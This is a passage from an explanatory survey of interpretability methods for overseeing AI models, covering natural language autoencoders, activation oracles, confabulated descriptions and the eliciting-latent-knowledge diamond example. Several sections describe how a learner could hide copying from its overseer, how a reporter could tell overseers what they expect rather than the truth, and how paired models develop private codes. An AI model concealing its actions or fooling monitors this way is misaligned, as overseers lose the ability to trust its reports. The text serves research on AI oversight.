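### Predicting the text through a list of concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang and colleagues took the correct answers from the text itself instead. They cut a passage from the web into three consecutive pieces, a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The learner reads the first two. An encoder compresses its activations on the middle piece into a short list of active concepts, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and a decoder has to predict the suffix using that list. The researchers train the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder learns to pass on whatever helps predict the suffix. This training needs no labelled examples, and the researchers can teach the decoder to answer questions later.

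The list lets an overseer see what an answer was based on. An activation oracle's answer comes out of a whole language model, but this decoder gets information about the activations only through the concepts on its list, and the overseer can check which ones were active. Somebody still has to name the concepts, as with a sparse autoencoder's features. Some concepts can also fall out of use during training, and Huang and colleagues had to add a second term to the loss to prevent this. Without it, the concepts covered less and became harder to interpret, or at least stopped improving.

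### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English, where a sparse autoencoder represents it as a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. They instead train a second model to rebuild the activation from the description, and count the description as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

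The verbalizer is a complete copy of the learner. Its input is a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. The researchers look up the vectors for the prompt's tokens as usual, but replace the placeholder's vector with the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description z one token at a time.

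The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the learner that stops at layer ℓ, the layer that h came from. It reads z inside another fixed prompt. The researchers take its activation at the last token, multiply it by a learned matrix and add a learned vector, and the result is the reconstruction AR(z). Training tries to minimise the average squared distance

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and the descriptions sampled for them.

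This loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and doing no better than the average gives 0.

The researchers also rescale all activations to the same length before measuring the error. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error then depends only on the angle between the original and reconstructed vectors. A description therefore scores no better if it conveys the original vector's length.

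Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This supervised stage brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. Each description's reward is minus its reconstruction error. (The published method also takes a logarithm, which the researchers now suspect does more harm than good.) Training makes the better descriptions in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. At the same time, ordinary regression improves the reconstructor on the same descriptions. The NLAs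 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require readable English. Some early runs without the supervised start ended in garbled text even though the FVE was rising, since two models trained together can develop a private code. The supervised start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but this is true only of the second stage. In the first stage, the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries in which another model guesses what matters in an activation. They write that the instructions for those summaries are deliberately leading and introduce unknown biases.

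### One activation and its description

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on a small model, Qwen3-8B, using activations from layer 24 of 36. For the initial supervised training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote summaries for five positions in each of 100,000 web documents. The reinforcement learning took 500 steps, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation, for a total of about a million descriptions.

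Each description could have at most 150 tokens. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a text of that length can carry no more than about 2,600 bits, and readable English carries far less. The activation has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A description can't record all of the vector, so the verbalizer has to learn which parts matter most for reconstruction.

One of the activations with a description in the paper comes from a web page about a university event. The page mentions Cornell gift cards for the winner and recognition for students who have completed three years of Korean, and the excerpt ends mid-sentence with "Through this event, the Korean Language Program would like to raise awareness of". The verbalizer received only the vector at the last word, "of".

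Its description has three parts. The first begins "UC Berkeley student organization presentation in US, promoting Korean language club at Loyola Chicago". The second describes the text's promotional purpose and includes an invented quotation, "We hope this event raises awareness of". The third covers the final words and what should follow them, "expecting Korean culture, Korean language learning or international students' contribution in US".

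That is a lot to get from a vector at the word "of". The description has the university setting, the Korean programme, the promotional tone, the unfinished phrase and a sensible guess at how it continues. It also names two universities, both wrong. An overseer who had the text would notice the mistake at once, but could not catch an equally confident mistake about the learner's intentions in the same way. (Šekrst and Geld object more generally that a description can be good enough to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does.)

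### What each method needs

| Method | Training data | Does the overseer ask a question? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Planted attributes, with questions and answers written by a language model | Yes | An answer |
| Activation oracles | Similar data from more varied tasks, plus ordinary text | Yes | An answer |
| Predictive concept decoders | Ordinary text, then questions and answers | Yes | An answer, with a list of active concepts |
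| Natural language autoencoders | Summaries written by a language model, then ordinary text | No | A description of several hundred tokens at most |

If an overseer already suspects something, asking an oracle about it is easier than hoping that an NLA's description will mention it. NLAs are more useful when the overseer has no idea what to ask, as in a case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They guessed that the training data included prompts that had been translated into English while the responses were left in the original language, and they later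 found such examples.

NLAs need far more computing power than linear probes. Reinforcement learning for the NLA on Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, because it trained two large models at once. Anthropic's verbalizers also write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position of a 1,000-token transcript at a single layer takes about half a million tokens. A linear probe needs a few thousand multiplications per position.

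The extra NLA training may not be worth it for an overseer who mainly wants answers to questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their NLA verbalizers into oracles by training them on the LatentQA data. These did better than oracles made directly from Claude Opus 4.6, but oracles first trained to reproduce the preceding text were often about as good and took less compute to train.

The researchers who introduced NLAs claim that NLA descriptions become more informative during training and are useful in audits. They tested the first claim on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using facts they could expect the activations to contain, and scores rose for all three models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test for Opus 4.6. They point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests. The scores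 are therefore evidence that the training works, but not that an overseer who has the transcript learns anything new from the descriptions.

Bazzani and Mossing found that more training can make the descriptions less useful. Results on all their evaluations improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen3-8B had solved without writing out any reasoning, and less useful for telling when an old book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training replaces details that help an auditor but contribute little to reconstruction with details that contribute more.

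Christiano's proposal rewards C for telling the overseer something useful, whereas an NLA's verbalizer is rewarded for helping another network rebuild a vector. The title of a copied novel might be decisive for the overseer but barely affect the vector at layer 24. Christiano's reward would favour mentioning the title, but calculating that reward during training would require somebody to know which novels were copied.

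Reading a single layer can also miss information. Bazzani and Mossing tested the NLA on models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. The NLA had been trained only on layer 24, but on six of these models it revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. They then built a version that reads 28 layers at once. It did better on these models and about as well or better on most other tests.

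To save computation, they also tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped reveal when the model had made up a fact, because the evidence was spread over the whole made-up passage. It stopped helping once the stretch was longer than the passage. Averaging also made the secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn.

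### Concepts of more than one token

The Jacobian lens shows single tokens, so it can show "black" but not "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends it to phrases without training a verbalizer. The paper's method, Concept Lens, gives the learner the source text and each high-ranking token from the lens, and the learner completes the token. For example, "black" might become "black hole" or "black coffee".

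To get a direction for each candidate, the method then prompts the learner to keep that concept in mind while reading an unrelated sentence about Paris being the capital of France. The direction is the learner's activations on that sentence minus their usual values. The method ranks the candidates by how closely their directions match the original activation. A fixed calculation on the activation therefore chooses among the learner's proposed names, so a candidate doesn't win just because it sounds likely.

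Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 fill-in questions that require an unstated intermediate concept, using five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the right concept appeared among the top ten entries at some middle layer for 36.6 per cent of questions. The figure was 54.5 per cent with the R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens meant to work better in early layers, and 21.7 per cent with an older method that uses a fixed list of 38,400 concepts.

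Most failures occurred because the right concept was not among the proposed candidates. When the researchers added it, it ranked in the top ten at least 80 per cent of the time on every model. They also tried replacing one concept's direction with another's mid-run. The answer that fitted the new concept entered the model's top ten in 28 to 61 per cent of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with at most 5 per cent for random directions. So the directions affect the answers, though often not enough to change them.

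In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of them contradictory. On the contradictory version, the highest-ranked concept was "contradiction between the statements". An overseer could have found the contradiction by reading the transcript, but not evidence that the model had registered it before answering confidently.

The Concept Lens also takes little compute. Given an existing lens, preparing all 52 layers used for Qwen3.6-27B takes about six minutes on one A100 processor. Gong and colleagues estimate 2,000 to 4,000 hours for a method that trains additional models to write free-form phrases for a single layer. But the Concept Lens only names concepts, while an NLA can write a sentence about how they are related.

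### Differences between two models

If an overseer has a model from before and after some training, it can subtract one set of activations from the other and ask for a description of the difference. For the same input x and the same position, this is

Δ(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x).

Whatever the two models share cancels out, so the description should be about what the training changed. It would show some effects of the history that Hubinger worried about, but it wouldn't recover the history itself.

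An NLA is trained on whole activations, so it isn't obvious that it can describe the difference between two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested this with arithmetic on activations within one model at a time. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". They tried about 30,000 such combinations, using the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never named the subtracted word.

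They then studied models trained to play Taboo, each keeping one word secret, with 20 such models for each of the four originals. Descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word for most of these models. The best positions were before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks, so an overseer could find the word without a clever question and before the model had written anything. Some correct descriptions were luck, because the NLAs tended to mention "book" whichever model they were describing.

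Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma 3 12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added a bonus to the usual reward whenever a description contained the secret word. On Taboo models not used in training, the share of descriptions containing the word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen, but only from 5.9 to 10 per cent for Gemma. Giving this bonus requires knowing the secret word, so this stage of training depends on labels.

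A model's habit is harder to find than a word. The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-7B with three versions of it trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent tried to work out from the descriptions what each version had been trained for, and received a grade from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler tools and needs no training. An agent that could only send the two models a few prompts averaged 1.80.

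The NLA's descriptions often contained the answer, but they typically opened with the genre and format of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent mistook the recurring remarks about genre and format for the main finding and missed the rest.

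## How can an overseer tell a true reading from a plausible one?

A verbalizer's statement about what the learner knew or intended may be a confabulation, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the activation it describes. The overseer usually has no independent record to check it against. If a verbalizer reports that the learner wrote a novel without copying, the overseer needs a reason to believe the report comes from the learner's activations. A language model could produce the same sentence without reading any activations, because most novels aren't copies.

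### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can watch the vault through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the vault's complicated machinery. The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people approve of.

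Suppose a sequence of actions lets a robber put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the real one. The predicted footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people approve the actions. But the predictor could hardly have predicted this footage correctly without representing the tampering in some form, so its activations should contain the information people need.

To extract this fact, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, a weaker AI system could operate the vault, so that any theft or tampering would be obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also answer correctly when people can't tell what happened.

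Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator takes only the actions and footage from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
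|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases reliably, and the reporters agree on them. Both reporters get the same score, so the score doesn't determine which one training will produce. If the labelers sometimes fall for a trick, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats their mistake.

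One proposed remedy is to favour simple reporters, but this may fail if the predictor represents the vault atom by atom. The remedy assumes that the translator is simpler than the human simulator, because the translator seems to need only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the vault. But a dictionary from atoms to diamonds could be longer than that model. As the predictor gets larger and its concepts less familiar, the dictionary may keep growing while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

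Another remedy relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor presumably computes where the diamond is before it computes what the camera will show. Suppose the reporter can read any of the predictor's activations, but is penalized for the computation that went into producing the ones it reads. The translator then gets a smaller penalty than the human simulator, because it can read the diamond's location from early activations, while the human simulator needs the later ones that contain the predicted footage.

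This fails if the robber tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it could still be stolen. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favours a reporter that answers "yes" even when the diamond has been stolen and the camera hides the theft.

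These counterexamples are deliberately extreme. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy once they can describe a coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want a method that would still work for systems far more capable than people. The counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

Experiments could provide evidence about whether a reading is true, but they run into the same circularity as tests of lie detectors. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that anyone who labels statements about an activation as true or false has either solved the problem or assumed it away. Researchers who test verbalizers therefore tend to use facts they can check in the transcript or have planted in the model.

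### How much of a description is true?

Many claims in NLA descriptions have no support in the text that the learner read. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text. In all four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support more than three-quarters of the claims, with 76 per cent for the two largest models and 93 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

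In one example, the text identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Scott Gellell, and then his full name as Tracy Ellzell.

The measure can overstate how often NLAs are wrong, because a correct statement about something the model was thinking would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention it. That can't explain the invented names, but it does mean that the 93 per cent is not an error rate for statements about the model's internal state. Nobody has measured that error rate directly.

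The same descriptions are informative enough that a language model given only a description could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Lek and colleagues also tested whether descriptions contain a text's details or only its topic, using pairs of similar texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model answered a question such as who lent the book, once from the right description and once from the description of the other text.

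They ran this test on NLAs they trained for three open models. Before reinforcement learning, the right description typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio rose to between 3 and 11. Part of the rise may come from the wrong descriptions becoming more misleading, but the descriptions clearly contain details about the particular text.

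Over the same training, the reconstructions improved, but the share of unsupported and contradicted claims also rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected training to reduce such confabulation, because deleting a true claim hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

### Why reconstruction lets false claims through

Training rewards an NLA for good reconstructions, so it does not penalise a false claim that the reconstructor ignores. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstructor used the claims in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA by replacing one claim at a time with a false one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. The
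 replacement made a noticeable difference for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims, although the reconstructions were good overall.

The true share is probably higher, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But many of the specific facts also seem to be missing from the activations. After correction for guessing, a probe for specific facts was about a third as accurate as a probe for the general subject. A verbalizer that writes specific-sounding prose about such an activation probably has to invent some of the details.

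Denamganaï describes an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner which shows that reconstruction can depend little on whether an NLA's claims are true. Zhang and Turner started one NLA with ordinary summaries and another with summaries full of implausible claims. After reinforcement learning, the two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7 per cent of the second's. The first NLA's figure had been 21 per cent before reinforcement learning.

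False claims can even improve the reconstruction. Dingeto also trained small NLAs on texts made from templates, so the true content was always known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote something false and the reconstructor relied on it. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that hadn't trained with that verbalizer, the false wording lost most of its effect, while true claims kept theirs. An overseer can check other NLAs for private codes the same way, but someone has to train the second reconstructor.

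These results support Šekrst and Geld's objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a number plate identifies a car without explaining how the engine works. Both authors worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or take one with nothing suspicious in it as proof of innocence.

### Identifying an activation and judging a claim about it

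Denamganaï tested this distinction on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. People couldn't have made the comparisons at the scale required, so the test used the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. It turned each candidate description into a vector, and the description whose vector made the smaller angle with the real activation won. This judge has an advantage over a human overseer because it compares the candidates with the activation itself. It was also trained with the verbalizer, so it should be able to decode any private conventions.

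The test used one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations. Denamganaï first compared the verbalizer's description of each activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The right description won all 320 comparisons.

Next, another language model changed one claim in each description and kept almost all of the wording. In a description of a conversation about trademark compliance, for example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright". A separate check confirmed that the meaning had changed in only about half of these rewrites, and the main result uses only those. The original description beat the altered version 60.2 per cent of the time, averaged over 35 conversations. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, from 47 to 73 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Rewrites with two or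 four changed claims were not consistently easier to reject.

The angles explain this result. The reconstructed vector is already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. If the directions were exactly perpendicular, the new angle θ would satisfy

cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives about 22.06 degrees. The false rivals did in fact increase the error by about 0.06 degrees on average. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a description usually hurt its score more than making one of its claims false.

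The scores may still contain a weak signal of truth. When Denamganaï replaced single words without deliberately making a claim false, the original won between 48 and 51 per cent of the time, somewhat less often than against the false rivals. The difference is small given how few conversations were tested.

Denamganaï also tested whether the released pair had developed a private language by having another model reword the descriptions. The typical rewording changed the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as much as substituting a description of a different conversation would. The pair therefore seems to communicate mostly in ordinary English. But a rewording that preserves every claim also preserves any false claim that acts as a code, so this test might miss codes like the ones in Dingeto's small NLAs.

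All these results come from one NLA, and the experiment assumes that the verbalizer's original descriptions are true. This is doubtful, because Lek and colleagues found that most claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA had no support in the text. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. If so, the judge is better at distinguishing true claims from false ones than the 60.2 per cent figure suggests.

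Anyone could also see that the rivals were false by reading the conversation, because their new content didn't appear in it. For example, an overseer could reject "copyright" because the user had asked about trademarks. Denamganaï didn't measure how well a reader with only the transcript would do, and didn't test claims about what the model planned or intended.

### Could a reader do as well with only the transcript?

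Researchers can test whether a verbalizer adds anything by giving the same questions to a model that receives only the transcript. If that model answers just as accurately, the verbalizer's correct answers don't show that it has read anything beyond the text.

Denamganaï states the principle behind this control. A reader's input settles a claim if the claim is true of every run that would have produced the same input. Adding an activation to a transcript can only rule out more possible runs, so the two together settle every claim that the transcript settles alone. A white-box reader, meaning one that sees inside the model, can therefore beat a transcript reader only on claims that the transcript alone leaves open but the transcript and activation together settle.

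The secret word of a Taboo model, which gives hints about the word but never states it, can be such a claim. *Activation Oracles* describes recovering the word, though someone reading the hints might guess it too. Readings from the positions before the user's message, where Blasi Núñez and colleagues got their best results, provide stronger evidence because the text there is the same whichever word the model has. Someone with only that text would have to guess at random.

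The principle assumes that the transcript reader can work out everything the text implies, but real readers can miss some of it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, a book's historical period, and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. With almost all of the 32 phrasings, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself.

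This is one of the better demonstrations that a verbalizer can bring out knowledge the model doesn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions made the information more usable for a weak reader, and a stronger overseer could have found much of it in the text.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied transcript controls to released activation oracles in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Because oracles are trained to reproduce the text near an activation, an oracle may recover that text and answer from it, as any reader could. Jakkli et al. call this text inversion. An oracle that works this way resembles the human simulator, because it recovers what an observer would have seen and infers the rest.

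One test for text inversion gave Qwen3-32B pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version missing a necessary piece of information. The experiment used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. The oracle received only the activations for these phrases, so the words were identical but the model's situation was different. It gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information. The experiment didn't use a probe to check whether the activations for those few words contained the difference, so they may not have.

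In another test, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 per cent of its answers were correct and specific. When the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5 per cent remained, or roughly 100 out of 2,300. In 15 cases, they then changed an earlier step so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but left the words whose activations the oracle read unchanged. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it was repeating a keyword from just before those words.

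An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what Qwen was concealing in its answers about politically sensitive events in China. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well. Sometimes the oracle revealed more when it received no activations at all, apparently because its training had weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Denamganaï reports that Li and colleagues found both problems more widely. A model could solve existing tests of verbalizers from the transcript alone, and verbalizers often reported their own knowledge instead of the other model's.

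The oracle did better in a test where the researchers pushed the model's activations slightly in a direction that represents pirates. The model's output hardly changed, and a language model that read the output noticed nothing, but the oracle, reading the activations, detected a difference.

Some of the poor results may come from the way the researchers used the oracles. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" to every yes-or-no question. On a test of whether the model was telling the user what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only half the time. When Bauer and colleagues compared the scores it gave to "yes" and "no", its AUROC was 0.83. (Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.60 on their own version of this test, so the habit of answering "no" can't account for the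 whole difference.)

Bauer and colleagues also asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. Given only the last token's activation, the oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. Its average rose to 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored when it read the full text. The oracle passed the transcript control in this case, but its score was low, and a larger model might have got more from the text.

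The control has been harder to pass for questions about what the model would have done in other circumstances. According to Bazzani and Mossing, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An overseer faces this kind of question when asking whether the learner would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching.

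### Training verbalizers to make fewer false claims

The simplest fix is to reward a verbalizer for making true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more steps with a language model judge that rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised claims the text contradicted. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text and lost little on most other tests. However, when the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

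A judge of this kind can only check claims about the text, so the reward has the same gap as the diamond reporter's training. A verbalizer could become more accurate about the facts the judge checks while still fabricating claims about the learner's intentions. An overseer would most like to know whether greater accuracy about the text carries over to claims about intentions, which this experiment doesn't show.

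Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead, because the usual one can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must output a single vector of length 1. A correct description of the activation as horizontal rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor then outputs (1, 0), its squared error is either 0 or 4, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same output has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description is true and useful but earns no extra reward.

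Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to determine which of the two is right. Compared with ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same models, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84 to 72 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, from 78 to 61 per cent on Gemma 3 12B, and from 81 to 73 per cent on Apertus, a Swiss open model. The descriptions remained about as informative, but most of their claims still have no support in the text.

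Denamganaï proposes adding closely matched false alternatives to training and rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that help to reject them. Nobody has yet shown that this works. In a preliminary test, a small classifier applied to the reconstructor's output scored 0.90 at distinguishing original descriptions from reworded ones, compared with 0.53 for the angle. The reworded descriptions were still true, so the test doesn't show that the classifier can recognise a false claim.

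A related attempt by Dingeto is a warning. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on, and the reward went up. But an independent check of individual claims found no improvement, because the verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. (Dingeto's preferred remedy is to train the learner itself so that chosen facts stay easy to read.)

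### Agreement and intervention

An overseer who can't retrain the verbalizer can ask it the same question several times. Bauer and colleagues tested this on the Taboo models, where an oracle's single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. They asked each question ten times and accepted a word only if at least eight of the answers gave it. The accepted answers were right 94.3 per cent of the time, but only 19.4 per cent of the questions produced one. For 1,000 questions, the overseer would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong from single answers.

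That is a good trade if a wrong accusation would do serious harm. But agreement between repeated answers can't reveal an error that the oracle makes consistently. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that became worse at reading a concept after further training on it, although the activations still contained the information. These oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers, so repeated sampling might well have produced agreement. An oracle's stated confidence doesn't solve this either, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that it is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

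Šekrst and Geld think an explanation should pass a test that doesn't depend on the explanation, such as the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried such an intervention on Claude's rhyming couplets. According to the NLA's description at the end of a first line, Claude was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" about half the time.

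This experiment shows that the reconstructor had found a direction that affects what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because pushing the activations towards "mouse" might produce that word even if Claude had not been planning to write "rabbit". The experiment is more convincing together with earlier research that used a different method and also found that Claude plans its rhymes.

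The meaning of a more abstract state is harder to establish. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the corresponding vector to the activations changed the model's choices, which they took as evidence that the description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may work like an extra instruction in the prompt. The state could be a belief, a representation of the task or a tendency to produce certain outputs, and the experiment would have the same result in each case.

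The same ambiguity affects claims that a model knows it is being tested. Several interventions changed the NLA's measure of this awareness in the expected direction, so the measure tracks some difference between tests and normal use. But the underlying state might represent something simpler, such as artificial wording or the usual format of a test. To check, an experimenter could compare the NLA's readings on a test that looks natural and an ordinary request that looks artificial.

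Denamganaï suggests a cleaner way to get examples with known answers. Researchers could keep a transcript fixed and steer the model into two different internal states. A reader that saw only the transcript would do no better than chance at telling the states apart, so any reader that did better would have to be using the activations. The pirate experiment is a small version of this. Researchers would need to confirm that steering had produced the intended state, for instance by checking what the model writes next. They would also need to confirm that the state resembled one that occurs naturally, because a verbalizer that recognises artificial states might still miss a real intention to deceive.

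An overseer can sometimes use a reading without trusting it. If a verbalizer names the novel that the learner copied, the overseer can compare that novel with the learner's text. A wrong title wastes some time but needn't lead to a wrong judgement. If the verbalizer reports that the learner copied nothing, the overseer has no book to check and would need to know how often the verbalizer misses copying.

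## Can the learner be trained to explain itself instead?

An outside reader has to work out what a learner's activations mean, whereas the learner's own later layers already use them. In 2016 Christiano therefore also considered having the learner write the explanation. The learner A outputs an action y together with a report z, the overseer B reads both, and training adjusts A to maximise

B(x, y, z) + λ·Info(x, y, z).

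Here B is the reward the overseer gives the action after seeing the report. Info measures how much the overseer learns from the report, and λ sets the weight of that term. Without the second term, the learner would have no incentive to give a report that lowers B.

Suppose the task is to write a novel, and the learner has three options.

| What the learner does | B | Info | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
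| Writes original work, with nothing to disclose | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copies and hides the source | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Copies and names the source | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + λ |

Hidden copying earns the most when λ is below 0.6, and disclosed copying earns the most when λ is above 0.6. Original work never earns the most, whatever the value of λ, because 0.8 is less than 0.9. A small λ leaves the learner with a reason to hide what it did, while a large λ rewards it for doing something wrong so that it can confess it. Punishing disclosed copying more severely would only raise the value of λ above which disclosed copying earns the most.

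Christiano's second attempt used two separate gradients. A gradient is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise a reward fastest. One gradient adjusts how the learner chooses y to raise B alone, and the other adjusts how it writes z to raise Info alone. If the learner has copied a novel, naming the source in z raises Info, and the resulting loss of B doesn't affect how it learns to write z. B is then 0.3 for copying and 0.8 for original work, so the first gradient moves the learner towards original work.

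That solves the example, but Christiano was not satisfied, because the action still earns more whenever the report fails to expose it. If the learner can rewrite a novel so thoroughly that its report can't identify the source, that kind of copying earns 0.9 again. If one network produces both outputs, both gradients change the same weights, so an adjustment that makes the actions look better may make the reports worse.

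### Paying for each confession only once

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes an overseer that learns from every report. It scores each action using all earlier reports, but before reading the one that accompanies the action. Info rewards a report only for what the overseer could not already have worked out. With λ = 0.5, the first disclosed copy receives 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. After that the overseer recognises the trick, so the next copy gets 0.3 with or without a report, which is less than the 0.8 for original work.

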